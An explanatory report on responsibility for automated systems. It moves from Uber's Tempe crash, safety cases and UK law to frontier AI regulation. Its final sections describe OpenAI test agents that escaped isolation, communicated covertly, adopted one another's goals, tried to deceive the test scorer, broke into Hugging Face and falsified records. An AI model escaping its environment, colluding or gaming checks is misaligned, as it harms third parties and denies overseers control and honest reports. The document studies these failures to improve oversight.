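The software detected Herzberg early but never determined where she was going. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

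Uber had also restricted emergency braking. When the software detected an emergency that called for hard braking, it waited one second while it checked the hazard and the driver had a chance to take over. The car covered about 60 feet in that second, and the driver heard no alert until the delay ended. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. Even after the delay, the software would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision altogether, not if it would only make the crash less severe.

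Volvo had fitted the car with its own automatic braking system, but the system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

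### Nobody in charge of safety

Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations had a safety manager's duties but no experience in safety management. About five months before the crash, the division cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars.

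Cameras filmed Uber's drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. In less than a year, their checks had still caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed the others.

The driver in Tempe, Rafaela Vasquez, looked down 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

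The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, and the company's failure to counter automation complacency, the tendency to watch a system less carefully as it proves reliable. Other contributing factors were Herzberg crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

When Uber resumed testing that December, it had removed the one-second delay, kept Volvo's braking switched on and put a second employee back in each car. A new camera system alerted drivers who looked away for several seconds. In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Some of these changes required new engineering, but Uber could have kept the second employee all along.

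### One guilty plea

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber, so it asked another county to decide whether to charge the company. Polk (2019), that county's attorney, replied in a short letter that she had found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part, but she did not explain her reasoning.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. Her lawyers said she had been looking at Uber's messaging program on a work phone while the show played on her personal phone. They argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by leaving her alone in the car. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez's only job was to keep her eyes on the road.

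Prosecutors therefore charged the employee who failed to look up, but not the company that had chosen the braking delay, let Volvo's system switch off and removed her colleague.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb blame in a similar way. The public holds the operator responsible for an accident that the operator had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

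Elish's main examples come from nuclear power and aviation. In 1979, operators at Three Mile Island shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, which partly melted. The press blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, and managers had ignored a recurring blockage in the filters. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot handed control to the pilots, two of whom had flown mostly in highly automated aircraft. The pilots misjudged a recoverable problem, and all 228 people on board died.

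The idea resembles the argument that doctors become "liability sinks" for medical AI, but Elish is writing about public blame, not about who must pay. She also accepts that operators sometimes escape blame. In the 1980s, a software fault caused the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine to give patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not have known, and by the time the press reported the accidents, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

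The Tempe case fits Elish's description only in part. The police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault, before investigators had published anything about the software. But Vasquez had to watch the road, not interpret a confusing set of alarms as the Air France pilots did.

A stronger criticism of Uber is that it made Vasquez's attention the last protection a pedestrian had. The NTSB reviewed research on people who monitor automated systems and concluded that humans are very poor at it, especially when failures are rare. Vasquez had already completed the same route 73 times with the software in control. A company that puts one person in that position should expect their attention to lapse and plan for it. Vasquez could be at fault for streaming a show, and Uber could also be at fault for relying on her attention in this way.

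### When companies pay

Cruise, which ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, had no driver to blame for a crash in October 2023. According to *The Engineer's Duty in the Age of Industrial AI* (2026), an article from the US engineers' association NSPE, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect her underneath, and it pulled over to the kerb, dragging her more than 20 feet.

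Cruise left the dragging out of the crash report it had to send to the federal road safety regulator. It was criminally charged over the report, not the taxi's driving, and fined $500,000.

A Florida jury divided responsibility more evenly in a case about Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which requires the driver to watch the road. In April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla in Key Largo when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle and the two people beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo survived.

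In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports awards of $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, Tesla argued that it should not be held responsible for a distracted driver, but the jury decided that the design and launch of Autopilot had helped enable his inattention. The driver, McGee, had already settled with the victims' side.

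The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal was still pending in August. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects in *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) that the verdict would require manufacturers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to reverse the verdict or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce them to about $128 million.

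Civil law is better suited to accidents with several causes because a civil jury can split fault by percentage, whereas a prosecutor must show that a particular defendant committed a crime. But the Florida verdict came more than six years after the crash and established only afterwards what Tesla should have done.

### Who is responsible under the British Act

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* assigns responsibility before a car goes on the road. A vehicle counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally while nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately, so a company can't obtain authorisation for a car and then rely on a watchful human to make it safe. Uber's test car would not have qualified, and neither would a car with a driver-assistance system like Autopilot.

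| Role | Responsibility |
|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | Ensure that the car continues to meet the self-driving test |
| Licensed operator of journeys with nobody in charge | Detect problems during the journey and respond to them |
| User-in-charge, a person in the car who could take control | Take over when the car properly asks |

The authorised entity and the operator must each be of good repute, financially sound and competent. The government can order them to correct failures or compensate road users. It can also suspend or withdraw a car's authorisation, for example if the car commits a traffic offence.

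The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* protects the user-in-charge from prosecution for how a car drives itself, for example if it breaks the speed limit. There are exceptions, such as using a car in a dangerous state, according to Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*. People who suffer damage can claim under a 2018 law without proving fault.

A car may still signal its user to take over. The government must write rules to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that users can perceive the signal and have enough time to prepare. In the Tempe crash, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime and handle the situation safely if the user doesn't respond.

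But the Act's protection would not help a safety driver in a trial like Uber's. It covers users of authorised cars, and a car that still needs someone to watch it can't be authorised as self-driving. A British company that tested such a car with a single, poorly supervised employee could leave that employee as exposed to prosecution as Vasquez was.

### A duty of candour, with prison sentences

The Act enforces a duty of candour through criminal offences. A company commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading information relevant to the safety of its vehicles, or fails to provide safety information that the rules require. It has a defence if it can prove that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

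The rules may also require the company to nominate an individual, with their consent, to be responsible for this information. If the company commits the offence, the nominated person commits it too, unless they prove that they took all reasonable precautions to prevent it. Other senior managers are guilty if they consented to the offence or connived in it. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

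The maximum sentence rises to 14 years if someone dies or is seriously injured in an incident of a kind that the missing information would have warned about. Suppose a British taxi company omitted from a required report that one of its taxis had dragged someone, as Cruise did. That person's injuries would not trigger the longer sentence, because they came before the omission. But if another of the company's taxis later dragged someone in the same way, the omission could become the more serious crime. The longer sentence appears to apply to the nominated person and guilty managers as well as the company.

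These offences give an employee with bad news a good argument to put to her manager. At Uber, a supervisor who knew how often drivers used their phones had little personal reason to insist on telling anyone outside the company. Under rules like Britain's, the nominated person would have to ask what checks on phone use had found, and could go to prison for ignoring the findings.

However, the duty covers the information a company provides, not its judgement that a car is safe. If a company honestly reports all its evidence but wrongly concludes that the car is ready, nobody has committed this offence. The Act does not require the nominated person to be an engineer or to belong to a profession. In England's health service, by contrast, a registered clinician signs the safety report itself, but does not face a possible 14-year prison sentence.

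### Careful, competent and not yet on sale

The Act requires the government to publish the principles it will use to judge whether a car is safe. These must be designed to make automated cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to improve road safety overall. This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

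The standard leaves room for dispute because a fleet might cause fewer deaths than careful drivers do and still make a mistake that no careful driver would make, such as pulling away with a person trapped under the car. A regulator who looks only at total deaths would approve the fleet, but one who asks how a careful driver would have behaved in that situation might not.

The government cannot authorise any car until Parliament approves the statement of safety principles. It consulted on a draft from 17 June to 9 September 2026. The draft has ten principles, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, and Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) lists cyber resilience and explainability among them. The government also plans to use the principles to assess fleets' performance every year. It expects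 the full framework by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026).

Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* reports that some provisions for automated passenger services, such as taxis and buses, are already in effect. Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) noted in June that the government had not listed any vehicle as automated under the 2018 law. No court has therefore had to decide how careful a competent driver is, or what precautions a nominated manager should take.

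International rules have moved faster. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation, number 185, covers vehicle approval. The forum adopted a parallel Global Technical Regulation at the same session. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the parallel text requires manufacturers to have a safety management system, to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, to make a safety case for the whole driving task, and to carry out monitoring after launch.

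Neither text relies mainly on pass-or-fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the drafters chose the safety case over a single performance threshold. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but called them a beginning, not a definitive validation of the technology.

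### How many miles would be enough?

A simpler method would be to drive the cars until the numbers proved them safe. For deaths, this takes an impractical number of miles.

Assume that careful human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, an invented round figure. A company wants to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars cause fewer. If the cars' true rate is *r* deaths per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is about e^(−*rn*). The company must drive far enough that cars with the human rate would have only a 5 percent chance of a clean record:

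e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *r*

With *r* at one in 100 million, the company must drive about 300 million miles without a death. With 500 cars each driving 200 miles a day, this would take more than eight years. If careful drivers caused half as many deaths, the distance would double to 600 million miles.

Cars twice as safe as human drivers could still fail this test. They would cause 1.5 deaths on average in 300 million miles, so their chance of causing none would be only 22 percent. After one death, the company would need about 474 million miles in total to support the same claim.

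The calculation also depends on the cars, roads and weather staying much the same. Companies update their software constantly, and each important change makes the earlier miles weaker evidence. Elish cites the research organisation RAND's 2016 report on this question, *Driving to Safety*, among warnings about how hard it is to be certain about driverless cars' safety.

Uber's fleet had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times before Herzberg's death. By the same formula, 50,000 trips without a death support only the claim that fewer than about one trip in 17,000 would be fatal. The software and its human drivers achieved that record together, so it is even weaker evidence of how safe the software was alone.

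Minor crashes happen more often, so a company can measure them sooner. If human drivers have one per million miles, three million miles without any would be enough. But minor crashes may have different causes from fatal ones. Of the 37 crashes and incidents that Uber recorded between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, 33 involved another vehicle hitting the test car, so they were of little use in predicting a collision with a pedestrian crossing at night.

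### Building a safety case

A safety case combines several kinds of evidence, because no single kind is sufficient. As with the stroke tool, smaller claims support a main one, and the argument must explain why they are enough to make it true.

Uber had no formal safety plan. The main claim of the safety case it would have needed is that it was acceptably safe for one driver to test this car on this route at night.

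| Supporting claim | Evidence to ask for | NTSB's findings |
|---|---|---|
| The software recognises people wherever they cross | Night tests with people crossing away from crosswalks | The design did not allow for them |
| The driver notices when the software fails | Recordings of how often drivers look away | Supervisors rarely checked; Vasquez looked down 34 percent of the time |
| The car brakes if both fail | Track tests of emergency braking | Uber had delayed its own braking, and Volvo's was off |

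The safety a supervising driver adds depends on how attentive the driver is. Suppose, using invented figures, that the software fails to react to one pedestrian in 10,000 and an attentive driver misses one in 100. If the failures are independent, both will miss one pedestrian in a million. But if the driver is looking down 34 percent of the time and misses everyone who appears then, both will miss about one in 29,000. The failures may not be independent either, because darkness can affect both the cameras and the driver, and reliable software makes drivers less attentive.

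Writing the case might have brought together facts that different parts of Uber already had. Uber's instructors used motorised dummies to train drivers to watch for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and drivers met such pedestrians on the road, but the software team had not allowed for them. An engineer who had to support the first claim in the table would have had a reason to ask what the instructors knew.

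Someone who did not write the safety case should then look for flaws in it, using the raw data as well as the summary. For the Tempe route, a reviewer could have watched ten hours of randomly chosen recordings. After the crash, outside reviewers recommended unannounced checks on Uber's drivers. They had the benefit of hindsight, but the cars already had cameras before the crash.

### Can a safety case mislead its own authors?

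People who write a safety case set out to show that a system is safe, so they may look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. This is confirmation bias, and it can happen without dishonesty. Uber's engineers could have presented 50,000 trips without a death as strong evidence of safety. They could also have presented the 18 drivers caught breaking the phone rule as proof that supervision worked, although so many violations from so few checks suggest that it didn't.

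Defenders of the method reply that a good case must include the evidence against it. Its authors can state in advance what would make them withdraw a claim, such as drivers looking away for more than five percent of a trip. The company can also pay a reviewer to argue that the car is unsafe. These measures reduce the bias, but they depend on the reviewer's independence. An outside body certified PIP's breast implants, but on its visits it saw largely what PIP had prepared.

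A safety case also has no natural pass mark. Two regulators could read the same document and disagree, and a company with skilled writers might do better than one with safer cars. A fixed test is fairer in this respect, but companies can design their cars to pass it. It makes sense to use both. A regulator could require every car to stop for a dummy pushing a bicycle across a dark road, and also expect the company to explain how the car copes with situations outside the test.

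The most practical objection is that a safety case goes out of date. A company can change its software overnight, and traffic will produce hazards that the company did not foresee. The UN rules therefore require manufacturers to monitor their cars in use and report what they find. Those reports are useful only if companies include findings that reflect badly on them. Britain's offences for withholding safety information support this method because they give a named person a strong reason to send the regulator evidence that contradicts the company's safety case.

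## Frontier AI companies: internal responsibility and the 2026 incidents

The maker of a self-driving car can describe the roads and hazards its safety case must cover, but the developer of a general-purpose AI model can't describe every use, because customers may use the same model to rank job applicants, draft contracts and look for security flaws in software. The EU, California and New York have therefore placed separate duties on developers of the most capable models, often called frontier models. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. None of these rules required a named person to certify beforehand that the test was safe.

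### Duties that follow the model

The EU AI Act classes Firm B's hiring tool as high-risk because of its purpose, but not the Firm A language model it runs on. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains why the Act has a separate category for the most capable models. A hiring tool harms people when an employer uses it on applicants, but a model can be dangerous because of what it can do, whatever its developer intended. That danger may arise during training, before the company has sold anything.

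The Act calls this systemic risk. It presumes that a model belongs in the category if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A common estimate multiplies the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the number of text fragments in its training data, and then by six. For an invented model with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments, this gives:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 4.5 × 10^25

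The model would be well over the threshold. Because the threshold is based on the scale of training rather than danger, the European Commission can also designate a smaller model with equivalent capabilities or impact.

The developer of such a model must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes how to do this, and companies that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission calls the Code a voluntary tool written by independent experts and says its safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. More than two dozen companies, including OpenAI, had signed the Code by December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

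### Four responsibilities inside a company

In Commitment 8, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) divides the management of systemic risk within a company into four responsibilities and suggests who could hold each one.

| Responsibility | Task | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company manages risk | A board committee or independent council |
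| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to serious incidents | The head of research or product |
| Support and monitoring | Help assess the risks and monitor how the company handles them | A chief risk officer who does not also run research or product |
| Assurance | Tell the board whether the arrangements are adequate | The head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate |

Suppose early tests suggest that a new model can find security flaws in hospital software. The head of research is responsible for the risk, so she arranges further tests and safeguards. The chief risk officer checks whether these are adequate. The internal auditor examines whether the whole process works, and the board committee questions all three. The head of research probably wants to launch the model soon, which is a good reason for someone else to monitor her decisions.

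The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends a similar division, known in banking and other industries as the three lines of defence. Researchers report to the chief executive, while the risk team and the auditors report to the board or its committees. A warning from the risk team can then reach the board even if the chief executive wants to ignore it.

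Commitment 8 also requires companies to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because safety tests and research compete for the same chips. Companies must also promote a healthy risk culture, signs of which include letting staff challenge decisions and not retaliating against workers who disclose risks.

On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret the commitment. It concentrates on the division of responsibilities, which the Commission considers most in need of clarification. It analyses the commitment's wording and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and recommends priorities for companies, with a detailed checklist for allocating the four roles. The report came more than 15 months after the Code,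 so many signatories had already written their own arrangements.

### What the Code leaves out

Under the Code, the teams that test models should have suitable expertise, but the people in the four roles need no professional qualification. A company could appoint a chief risk officer who has never worked in safety engineering. The Code also gives this officer no veto over a launch and no personal duty to the public. If she approved a misleading assessment, she might lose her job, but she would have no licence that could be taken away, unlike a safety officer in England's health service.

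Companies also keep much discretion over how to judge risk. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, finds that differences in methods and reporting make companies' assessments of biological risk hard to compare. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) adds that a developer decides what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, but does not have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public list of such choices that would make them visible without dictating them.

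### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. This computing threshold is ten times the EU's, so the invented model above would fall below it. New York's RAISE Act is similar. The comparison below uses the version Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators agreed on in December 2025.

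| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required |
| Report of a serious incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Specific protection for staff who work on these risks | None of its own; general employment law applies |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required |
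| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

A safety framework is a company's policy for identifying and controlling catastrophic risks. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Violations are also harder to prove when a company's commitments are vague. In February 2026, Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model and that OpenAI denied the accusation.

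California's whistleblower rules would help an employee like the data scientist who doubted the stroke tool, if she worked on catastrophic risks at a frontier company. She could report a serious danger to the state attorney general, and the company could not lawfully punish her for it. But the law doesn't require her to refuse dangerous work or let her stop a test.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he argued that rules for only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. SB 1047's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, then softened his second bill to overcome industry opposition.

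### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is an online platform where people share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was using 898 tasks to measure how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off some of their usual safeguards because refusals would have made the models' abilities hard to measure. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

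Each agent was supposed to work alone, without access to the internet. The agents got around both restrictions, exchanged messages and broke into Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents communicated and 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the research group Redwood. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and later said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

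OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates in this timeline:

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | After repairs, OpenAI has restarted the tests, and agents find a new way to communicate |
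| 11 July | The main attack on Hugging Face begins |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and it connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

California's law did not require OpenAI to report any of this. KQED explains that a reportable incident must kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Companies send any required reports to the state's emergency office, not to the public. New York's law sets a shorter deadline, but that would make no difference for an incident the law didn't cover.

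### Who was responsible for the test?

According to OpenAI's account, the company failed to connect what different people knew. The leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know about the message board or understand how significant the agents' communication was, although another team had seen some of it in May. They fixed the faults they had found, and the tests resumed. Uber had a similar problem before the Tempe crash. Its instructors trained drivers for a hazard that its software team had not allowed for.

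Under Commitment 8, a research executive would own the risk of such a test, and someone outside research would monitor how it was managed. These roles cover the company's risk management as a whole, but they do not require anyone to sign a statement that a particular test can safely start, or restart after a fault. Anyone signing such a statement on 8 July would have had to support the claim that agents could not reach the internet. The sightings in May were strong evidence against that claim, and asking each team for contrary evidence might have revealed them.

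It is also unclear how far the EU's duties covered this test, because they apply to companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, and OpenAI did not intend to release the main model. The Code calls for signatories to manage risk throughout a model's life, including development, but a company could argue that the Act does not cover a model it never sells, even though a model can do damage before anyone decides whether to sell it.

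### What the investigators concluded

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal an answer key. Many agents had impossible tasks. They soon found a way to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks, but wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check their method, so they looked for ways to deceive it.

OpenAI agrees that cheating drove the incident and identifies three other causes: agents kept working on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents' extra effort did not improve their scores, because OpenAI's scorer checked only the answer.

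OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It delayed training of its most advanced models and promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of agents' reasoning. These measures address the causes OpenAI found, but its published summary includes more about the agents' decisions than about its managers' decisions.

The outside investigation could not fill that gap. OpenAI set its scope, which excluded the company's own investigation and planned fixes. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, received more than a thousand records of agents' actions and reasoning, and relied heavily on AI tools to read them. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important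 to their conclusions.

They also acknowledge that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate again, and that this concern influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their findings, which are detailed and often unflattering to OpenAI. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did that week, but it can't establish who at OpenAI should have prevented it.

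### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, using a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company broke its internal policies, ignored or missed earlier warnings, misled the public about its safeguards and obstructed the state's investigation.

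According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had disclosed only 27 such incidents publicly. The two sides also appear to differ on how OpenAI learned of the attack, though in both accounts it learned only after the attack was over. The complaint says OpenAI claimed it found out from Hugging Face. OpenAI's August account says that its own security alert revealed the attack and that it then notified Hugging Face.

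Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, repay money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from them. He also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 losses of control for each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

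If it instead counted a million customers whom both defendants misled, the penalty would be $5 billion. The court orders could matter more than the lower figure, because a judge could require specific controls on future tests.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he pointed to the company's published reports and stronger safeguards. Other companies having the same problem is a fair reason for industry-wide rules, but it doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI broke its own policies. No court has ruled on the claims.

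The complaint names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. It also lists 100 unnamed parties, a common way to leave room for later defendants, but names no manager who approved the tests. Alabama has opened its own investigation, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). In Europe, the new product liability directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under it.

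### The Commission's questions

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and request corrective measures. So far it has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission wants to know how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU, and how each company has changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

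These requests do not accuse either company of breaking the law. In an open letter, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urge the EU to go further if necessary, by running its own evaluations, imposing fines and removing models from the market. They also warn that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify them. The Commission could ask who approved the restart on 8 July, which METR's investigators had no mandate to find out.

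### How the safety frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI compared 12 AI companies' frameworks with the risk management established in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic's scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere's scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

They also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice of any competitor on every criterion.

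| Area | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is largest in governance, which includes the roles in Commitment 8. The median score for a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and only Anthropic described a similar position in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Other industries have long had these roles, so AI companies could create them without waiting for new research. Analysing the risks of frontier AI is harder, and even the best practices combined scored only 39 percent.

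All 12 companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without giving a way to measure them, or said they "may consider" pausing development. Several judged their risk relative to competitors', so if one lowered its standards, others could follow without breaking a promise. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models approached certain limits, KQED reports.

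These scores measure what companies have written down. A company with a brief framework might have a strong safety team, and one with an impressive framework might not follow it. The scoring also involves judgement, and one of the researchers, Siméon Campos, helped develop the model of good practice behind the criteria. The study dates from December 2025, so it doesn't reflect later changes. Even so, if a framework doesn't say who can stop a launch, regulators and employees can't use it to show that the wrong person made the decision.

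### What a model test can prove

Companies use hacking tests like OpenAI's to measure what a model can do and decide which safeguards it needs. A model that fails under the test's conditions might do better with more time, better tools or, as in July, help from other agents.

Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. Suppose one agent in 10,000 tries to escape its test environment. The chance that 1,000 independent trials would reveal no attempt is:

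(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.90

A company could therefore run 1,000 trials and have a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If it then ran 50,000 agents, it should expect about five attempts. If agents can communicate, one success may be enough, because the others can copy it. The calculation for self-driving cars had a similar weakness, but one car's mistake doesn't normally spread to thousands of others.

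Test records can also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 percent of the records evaluated. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in ordinary use.

### Outside verification or in-house assurance

Companies have good reasons to keep much of this work in-house. Their staff know the systems best and can act within hours, while an outsider may need weeks to understand them. Outside access creates another way for trade secrets, or the model itself, to leak. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI limited how much of the agents' raw reasoning METR's investigators could quote. A full public account of a successful attack could also help criminals copy it.

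These arguments support confidentiality more than they support excluding outsiders. Inspectors can examine secret material without publishing it. The US accident investigators who studied Uber's car do this with commercial data, and they did not need an invitation from Uber. In July, by contrast, OpenAI decided who could investigate, which dates the investigators covered and which questions they answered.

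Kierans and colleagues argue that companies' secrecy makes it hard or impossible to verify their safety claims, while competition gives them a reason to move quickly. The UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar view in November 2026. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists gaps in British regulation, including in independent verification of safety claims, legal powers to access models, mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protection. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. It wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder.

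The EU's Code already generally expects signatories to have independent evaluators test their models, but it allows exceptions, for example when a company has searched and found nobody suitable. The AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence these evaluators need, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Without agreed standards, evaluators could vary as widely as New York's bias auditors. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier companies, which would give officials faster access but could bring them too close to the people they supervise.

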